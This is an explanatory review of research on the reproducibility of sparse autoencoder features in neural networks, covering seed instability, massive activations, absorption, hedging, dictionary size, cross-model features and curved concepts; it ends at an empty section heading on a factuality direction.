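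How often a latent fires partly explains how closely it matches its partner from another run. In Song and colleagues' experiments, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent latents averaged 0.96. This fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the explanations of paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3, and those below 0.11 received 1.7.

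When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Across models and layers, the share varied from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries did not always raise the share; in an early layer of GPT-2, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut it from 22% to 9%.

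### Different directions in the same subspace

When a latent fails to recur, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations or covered it with different directions. Suppose 20 features all have directions in one plane. Two suitable directions are enough to rebuild any vector in the plane, so an SAE can cover it in many equally good ways, and separate runs may find the same plane but represent it with different latents.

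Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The latents learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but together they covered a similar subspace in each run.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents seem to behave similarly. Their directions use the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable latents. The main axes of the unstable latents in one SAE also captured the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as those latents' own main axes did.

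However, 59 to 65% of 768 dimensions is still 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so much of the overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic model shows how instability can arise but doesn't prove that it arises this way in real models. Concepts that a model represents along a curve could also cause instability, because many different sets of directions can approximate the same curve.

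### When the most important latents don't recur

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found an exception to the rule that stable latents matter most. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rises when the latent's strength is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Four other models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

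The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token in a text. They barely depend on what the text is about, and they seem to give the attention mechanism a place to direct attention that it doesn't need elsewhere. They are so large that a single axis accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied.

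This axis is the same in every run, but a TopK SAE can rebuild it in infinitely many ways. Write v for the axis and u for any direction at right angles to it, and let the activation be a times v. One latent along v would be enough. Two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides, work equally well:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

a × d₁ + a × d₂ = a × v

The parts along u cancel, so another run can use a different perpendicular direction, w. If w is also perpendicular to u, every latent in one run has a cosine similarity of just 0.25 with every latent in the other, although both runs reconstruct the activation perfectly.

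The same example shows why such latents look important. Setting d₁ to zero breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of length a, as large as if the SAE had left out the whole activation. Three quarters of the error's squared length lies along u, where the model had no signal. Real dictionaries behave similarly. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the main axis caused 88 to 100% of the rise in loss.

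Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents that ever fired, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of the models pointed at least slightly along the main axis, leaving almost none to represent anything else.

They solve this by removing the main axis from the activations, training the SAE on the rest and adding the axis back to its output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, they instead leave latents that point partly along the axis out of the ranking, which raised the share to at least 77.5%. In two Gemma models, where the axis accounts for less of the variance, the most important latents already recurred about 90% of the time.

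The correction also produced more useful rankings. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the top 50. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the latents along the axis raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. Retraining the SAE without the axis made explanations of the 100 most important latents noticeably more accurate for Pythia-1.4B, but lowered the scores for two other models.

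The same axis distorts measures of reconstruction. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside the axis.

These results are mostly compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who sampled at random from all the stable and unstable latents, while Delisle and Tan looked at the top of the ranking, where a small group of latents can dominate. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents were slightly more likely to recur, with a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.19. If the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues contained about 65 tiles, as Delisle and Tan's did, only four or five of every 100 unstable latents would have been tiles. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but it needs a direct test, because a large sample of unstable latents should still include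 some very damaging ones.

The main axis does not explain most of the disagreement between runs. Removing it left the share of all latents that recur about the same, at 44 to 68%.

### Making runs agree

Changing the sparsity rule is one way to get more agreement between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

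| Kind of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but the worst reconstruction. The example of the two latents at 60 degrees suggests why the penalty helps. Rebuilding the vector takes a total strength of 2a with those two latents but only a with a single latent along v, so the penalty favours the single latent, which is the same in every run.

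A small L1 penalty can be added to TopK without losing its accuracy. Delisle and Tan tried this on Pythia-1.4B, with these results for one pair of runs:

| Weight of the penalty | Top 50 latents that recur | All latents that recur | L0 | Variance outside the main axis left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62.5% | 64 | 22.8% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 67.5% | 63 | 22.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 79.4% | 62 | 23.4% |
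| 3 | 100% | 87.6% | 50 | 27.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 92.8% | 8 | 53.5% |

Up to a weight of 1, agreement between runs increases with almost no loss in what the SAE represents. Above 1, agreement increases further because the SAE represents less. Two runs on the same data may also agree on a direction that the model doesn't use, because the L1 penalty encourages both to merge features that often occur together.

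Jedryszek and Crook penalised the SAE's weights instead of its activity. With this penalty, the strictly shared fraction on Pythia-70M rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the 35% counts only latents that survived training, and with k = 40 about 90% of all latents died. The number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 of 16,384 to roughly 600 of 1,699. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the output in the expected way 13% of the time, up from 6%. This comparison excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because the explanation method gave no valid explanation for them. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would do similarly well, but they did not train one.

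Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary's reconstruction was nearly as accurate as an ordinary SAE's, and its average explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. A dictionary built from the least common latents did worse than one trained for the same amount from random weights. The pooled dictionary is stable partly because its latents were chosen for recurring, but some became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Scores on two benchmarks of how well latents isolate concepts fell slightly, and the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

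*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best latent strengths for each activation, both during and after training. It also discourages similar latents from firing together. On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the true directions and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. In two vision models and two language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for strengths over the average of six kinds of SAE, which is an easier comparison than the best of the six.

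Another experiment shows that the search has to be part of training. When Choi and colleagues kept a trained SAE's dictionary and searched only for better strengths, an L1 SAE with good directions improved from a correlation of 0.83 with the true strengths to 0.98, while a TopK SAE with poor directions stayed at 0.02. In the synthetic data, runs that agreed more with each other also tended to be closer to the truth, and for directions the correlation between the two was 0.90. The true features in these data had random directions and were active independently, so this test doesn't cover correlated features, which can lead every run to the same mistake.

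### Whether an ablation carries over

Researchers often study a latent by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing how the model's output changes. If the result concerns the model and not a particular SAE, then ablating the matching latent from another run should have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. An ablation carried over if

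‖change from the second latent − change from the first‖² ≤ 0.25 × ‖change from the first‖²

summed over the model's outputs on 500 images.

Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The ablation carried over for 12% of pairs in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. It carried over for none of 4,608 pairs when Li shuffled the partners, and for none when the second SAE kept random decoder directions.

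The 0.7 threshold was necessary but not sufficient. No pair passed unless both its encoder and its decoder similarities were above it, but in the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition failed. Before the later layers have acted on it, the error for a pair is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity in firing and r is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. If the latents fire identically, r and ρ are both 1 and the error is 2 − 2c. At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit of 0.25. The error only falls to the limit when c reaches 0.875, so the usual threshold is too low to show that one latent can replace another. Using this formula alone, Li correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

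Li also tried to replace the first latent with a combination of latents from the second SAE, in case one run had split what the other kept together. Even a weighted sum of every latent in the second SAE worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs in each setting. Two runs may cover the same subspace, yet the second may contain no replacement for a particular unstable latent from the first, because the latents that span the subspace fire on different inputs.

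Researchers have tested this less in language models. In the experiment with "is" and "are", Delisle and Tan repeated the intervention with the matching latents from other runs, and the success rates stayed within half a percentage point. They had first corrected their rankings for massive activations, so most of these latents were ones that recur.

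## What happens to features when the dictionary or its training data change

Changing only the random seed is the mildest change a researcher can make to an SAE. Anyone who trains one also has to choose the number of latents, the sparsity and the training text, and nobody knows the right choices for a real model. Latents can split, absorb one another or blend together as the dictionary's size changes. If a language model had a definite list of features, one would hope that a larger dictionary kept the latents of a smaller one and added rarer ones.

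### Splitting

A latent splits when a larger dictionary replaces it with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on their small language model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of characters. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one firing mainly on letters, one mainly on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

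At least some of these distinctions affect the language model's predictions. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token of digits is never followed by another digit. The latent for digits therefore raises the probability that the next token is digits much less than the latent for letters does.

Splitting can also be harmless. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that an SAE in Google's Gemma Scope collection has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase L and another for those that start with a capital L. A researcher who wants all the tokens that start with L can combine the two. But Bricken and colleagues found that latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so they do not form a simple tree. A latent may therefore correspond to a group of latents in another dictionary, and Suvorikova and colleagues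 recommend comparing groups and whole dictionaries as well as single latents.

### Absorption

Absorption is a more harmful kind of splitting, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead.

The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to recognise words starting with S. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter of "short". The ablation had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction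 beforehand.

The sparsity rule explains why this happens. Write **a** for the direction of the parent concept, "starts with S", and **b** for that of the child, "short". Suppose that both have length one, that they are at right angles, and that the child never occurs without the parent. The input is then either **a** or **a** + **b**. One dictionary can have a latent for each direction. Another can keep the latent for **a** but replace the second with a merged latent that points along (**a** + **b**)/√2. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but at different costs:

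| Input | Latents for **a** and **b** | Latents for **a** and the merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 active, total strength 1 | 1 active, total strength 1 |
| **a** + **b** | 2 active, total strength 2 | 1 active, total strength 1.414 |

In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Merging the two lowers the average total strength from 0.30 to 0.27 and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore has a lower loss if it merges them, even though it has enough latents to represent them separately.

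The parent latent has to switch off when the child is present, because the reconstruction would otherwise include **a** twice. Its encoder can do this by taking the input's dot product with **a** − **b**, which is 1 for the input **a** and 0 for **a** + **b**. The parent latent is therefore inactive on **a** + **b**, even though **a** is still present at full strength. Comparing decoder directions would not reveal this, because the parent latent's decoder direction is **a** in both dictionaries.

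Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input that also contained the child. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the latent did not fire at all.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

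### Hedging

Conversely, if an SAE is too small and has a latent for only one of two related features, that latent can reduce the reconstruction error by pointing partly towards the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE. The parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. Ideally, the latent would have pointed along the parent alone, but it also included the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight.

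A short calculation gives almost the same figure. If the latent is tilted by an angle θ from the parent towards the child, and the SAE has no offsets, the average squared error is

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term comes from inputs with only the parent, and the second from inputs with both parent and child. The error falls from 0.050 with no tilt to a minimum of 0.038 at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the child has 0.24 times the parent's weight. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent the tilt, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for the first picked up a negative amount of the second.

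To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If the existing latents had been hedging, they should now lose some of what the new ones represent. This happened at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 and below. When the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, it fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

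Cosine similarity, the usual test for whether latents in two dictionaries match, can easily miss hedging. Two directions 13 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so a hedged latent can reappear in many dictionaries even though it points partly towards something else.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so changing the size alone cannot remove both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, although more weight worked better on one benchmark.

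Sometimes it is cheaper not to separate related concepts at all. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers an SAE that pays a penalty λ for each active latent. Suppose that a text mentions k kinds of fruit, and that each has a direction made up of a shared fruit part and its own part of size α. Separate latents cost kλ. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of kα², so it is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

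For three fruits with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang also calls this absorption, but here the general latent replaces the specific ones, which is nearly the reverse of the "short" case.

### The case against canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that no size of dictionary gives the true list of features. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). It tests completeness and atomicity, mostly on eight SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 latents.

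"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already there and had to replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the paper sorts latents into these two groups by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2.

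The smallest SAE has 768 latents and the next smallest has 1,536. Of the 1,536, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The other 879 latents did have a close counterpart, and since the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, some of them must share one, as one would expect from splitting.

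This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it is weak evidence against the existence of a definite list of features, because Peng and colleagues also expect a small dictionary to leave out rarer features.

A test of whether latents can be broken into smaller parts poses a more serious challenge. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

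The parts also resembled latents that an ordinary SAE of similar size learns from the model's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained just the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. So the large dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of latents from a small one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of a typical direction remains unexplained. Absorption could also produce the same breakdown. Einstein was a scientist in every text, and his name always starts with E, so a latent for Einstein could absorb the directions for "scientist" and "starts with E" even if the model had a separate direction for Einstein. The experiment can't distinguish a concept with no feature of its own from one whose latent has absorbed more general features.

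Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, which is good advice whether or not canonical units exist.

### Directions that persist in larger dictionaries

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues published the strongest evidence so far that many directions persist when the dictionary size changes. They tested their theory's predictions on two text-embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search, so these SAEs reconstructed one vector per text instead of one per token.

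Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The figures were lower, at 59.7% and 66.4%, when the researchers instead compared the texts on which latents fired, with a correlation of at least 0.7 as the threshold.

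These figures are consistent with the stitching results, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's directions and still consist mainly of new ones. Leask and colleagues asked how much of the larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of the smaller one survives in it.

For Gemini, Peng and colleagues also trained a second SAE at three of the sizes with a different random seed, and retrained the same three with k = 128 in place of the original 32 or 64:

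| Latents | Matched in the second run | Persistent in all larger dictionaries | Persistent after retraining with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Almost all of the smallest dictionary's directions recur when it is retrained with another seed, but about two-fifths are missing from at least one larger dictionary. This is probably because a small SAE has to blend related features and blends them the same way each time. If so, agreement between seeds shows only that the blend is the best solution for a dictionary of that size.

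As an example of a blend, Peng and colleagues describe a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers toys and films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these.

Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one from the same dictionary about 80 to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

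### Parent features that vanish and return

The theory also predicts that a parent feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, for pets, dogs and cats. If the SAE has only one latent for the family, that latent points mostly along the pet direction, with a little of the other two. With two latents, the best choice is one for pets that are dogs and one for pets that are cats, so no latent fires on all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. In this account, hedging (the single mixed latent) and splitting (the separate dog and cat latents) are intermediate stages before the dictionary is large enough to represent each feature separately.

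They found this pattern for words that start with "a". At each size, they picked the latent that best identified these words and measured how often it fired on words with particular first two letters:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. That dictionary's direction for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, much like the merged latent for "short".

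It is less clear that the larger dictionary size brought the parent back, because Peng and colleagues had also raised k, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they trained smaller dictionaries with k = 128, the parent no longer disappeared, and they suggest that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. These runs did not include a dictionary with 2,048 latents, but their explanation is consistent with the toy calculation, in which merging helps because it uses one fewer active latent.

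The sparsity limit may also explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, while Peng and colleagues found that general (parent) latents recovered. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and only a loose enough sparsity limit makes it worth keeping the general latent active as well. But the two groups studied different kinds of model, and nobody knows in advance how loose the limit should be.

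Peng and colleagues ran broader tests on three hierarchies, covering first letters, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They scored the best single latent for each category by F1. At every level of each hierarchy, the average F1 was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

### Changing the training data

An SAE learns from a particular collection of text, so its directions could reflect that collection more than the model. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a full collection of texts and on four subsets of it. They made the subsets by dividing most of the collection twice, once by whether a dataset used Wikipedia and once at random. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in a dictionary trained on another set.

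They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%. Both methods used the same texts, so similarity between the collections can't fully explain why the SAEs agreed more. But PCA is a weak baseline here, because a slight change in the data can rotate two of its directions if the data vary almost equally along them. PCA also forces every direction to be at right angles to the others.

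A second SAE trained on the same text with another seed is a better comparison. Peng and colleagues did not report one at this size, but its match rate would probably fall between the 87% for 4,096 latents and the 54.5% for 32,768. Most of the match rates between SAEs trained on different collections are below that range. Those SAEs also started from different random weights, so the 26 to 59% reflects both the seed and the text, and changing the text seems to reduce agreement somewhat further.

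Most of the latents that matched were common in both collections. This fits the idea that each SAE learns the features that appear most often in its own training text. For example, an SAE trained without legal documents may lack a latent for contract clauses even if the model represents them well. A direction may therefore be missing because of the text the researcher chose, rather than because the model lacks it.

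### How far these results conflict with disagreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents, which is lower than a persistence of 70% largely because of dictionary size. Their dictionaries had 32,768 latents, and at that size Peng and colleagues found 54.5% agreement between seeds. Both groups found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match.

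The proportion of persistent directions also depends on the denominator. The Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents has 2,974 persistent directions, which is most of that dictionary but equal to only about 2% of the number of latents in the largest one. A small dictionary can consist mostly of stable directions while a large one contains many unstable ones. Peng and colleagues did not train the largest dictionary a second time, so how much of it would recur is unknown.

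The type of model could explain some of the remaining difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling and punctuation. An embedding that summarises a whole text for search probably carries less of this detail than the residual stream at each token. If so, stable features would be easier to find in embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

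### The same features in separately trained models

Researchers can compare latents from two models by the texts on which they fire, but not directly by their directions, because each model has its own activation space. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer language models this way that differed only in their random seeds. A typical latent from one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

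Latents that fire on the same text can appear to have different effects. The activations of the two Arabic-script latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Much of the disagreement involved tokens that were unlikely anyway. When Bricken and colleagues looked only at the tokens that actually came next, latents that fired together also tended to have similar effects.

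Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models, which came from different companies. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The true numbers could be somewhat higher because the search was approximate. Some of the shared latents are very specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, a plant.

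Other researchers have tried to carry features across models instead of matching them afterwards. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves whole SAEs from one model to another. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of latents for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a shared latent has a different direction in each model but is meant to stand for the same thing.

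The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its latents' strengths were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Some of this correlation results directly from the training objective, because the loss is lower when latents from one model help reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models, not that the models share a natural set of features.

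Adding a model that played no part in the original training is a harder test. Ognev and colleagues kept the shared latents and their descriptions fixed, trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model, and got reconstructions nearly as accurate as those of a dedicated SAE. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE trained on activations from four models, converted into a common space. Each model activated 32 latents on an input, and two models shared roughly 24 of them (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). The overlap was just as large for pairs that included a model not used to train the SAE.

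Together, these results make it unlikely that the shared latents are accidents of one model's random starting weights. But language models learn from similar text, so words that often occur together could still lead them all to learn the same blend of concepts.

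## When a concept is not one fixed direction

Most comparisons between dictionaries assume that the model has one fixed direction for each concept and that an SAE either finds it or misses it. But some concepts need several dimensions, so no single direction can represent them. Also, a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation may no longer do so at the end.

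### Concepts on circles and curves

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, and a researcher reads the activations along the direction of Monday. Monday gets the highest reading, 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62, so that reading alone does not distinguish them. Readings along two directions at right angles identify every day.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports circles of this kind for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Saturday.

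In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found that temperatures and ages lay along curves in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, while colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, but a model with a separate direction for each day might behave similarly.

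Researchers still dispute whether a ring is the right description. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests it on Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The most informative prompts pair days that are not adjacent. If the model represented uncertainty by moving around a ring, its representation of a text that could mean Monday or Wednesday would resemble that of a text about Tuesday. The representation would not involve Tuesday if each day had its own direction.

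### A few latents for the whole curve, or many for its parts

Each latent in an SAE has one fixed direction and a strength that cannot be negative, so the SAE needs several latents to represent a curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In compact capture, the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on the curve. In tiling, each latent covers only part of the curve.

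For example, suppose all seven days share a component of length 1, and each also has a part of its own that lies on a circle of radius 1 at right angles to the shared component. A day at angle θ is then the vector (cos θ, sin θ, 1). Three latents are enough to rebuild every day if they point along (2 cos φ, 2 sin φ, 1), with φ equal to 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The strength of each latent is

0.745 × (1 + cos(θ − φ))

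This is never negative, and the three contributions add up exactly to the vector for the day. Alternatively, an SAE can have one latent for each day:

| Solution | Latents in the dictionary | Latents active on one day | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | 3 | up to 3 | 2.24 |
| One latent per day | 7 | 1 | 1.41 |

A small dictionary favours the first solution, while a tight sparsity limit or an L1 penalty favours the second if the dictionary is large enough to hold it.

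Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal encoder can rebuild a curve in a k-dimensional subspace from a compact group of latents if three conditions hold. The subspace must be spanned by k latents, the reconstruction error must be low, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). For three latents this limit is 0.2, which is very strict, since absorption can produce merged latents with a similarity of around 0.7 to the general latent.

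They then trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Compact groups covered the shapes best when k was near 4. A lower k split the shapes across unrelated latents, while a higher k made many redundant latents fire at every point.

Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B also failed to find compact groups. On average, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Bhalla and colleagues call this in-between state "dilution", in which many latents with overlapping ranges share the curve and no small group accounts for it. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Each of these latents has a simple description, but none shows that the model places the years in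 order along a curve.

### Why the subspace recurs and the directions do not

In the example with three latents, nothing about the week determines where the first latent should point. Rotating all three by 60 degrees around the shared axis gives another dictionary that rebuilds every day perfectly, with the same total strength. But no latent in the new dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with any latent in the old one. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, none of the latents match, even though the two dictionaries span the same three-dimensional subspace.

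Any other angle would work equally well, so the random starting weights can determine which version an SAE learns. Tiling can also be arbitrary. Temperatures, unlike days of the week, have no natural boundaries, so one run might divide them at 10 and 20 degrees and another at 15 and 25.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain some of the disagreement between training runs. The subspaces of unstable latents in GPT-2 overlap, which fits this suggestion, but most of those latents respond to spelling and punctuation, which do not obviously lie on curves.

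If the unit that recurs is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find the group. Latents that share a curve can point in quite different directions, so comparing their decoder directions is not enough. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for days, colours and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to recover the groups. The two best measures were based on which latents fire together, and one of them was an Ising model, a method from physics. For each pair of latents, it estimates how much activity in one raises or lowers the chance of activity in the other, after accounting for all the other latents. Latents that jointly rebuild a curve tend to fire together, while latents that tile it tend not to, so a strong positive or negative link suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

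When applied to a whole dictionary, this method recovered the groups for temperature and colours. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

### A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

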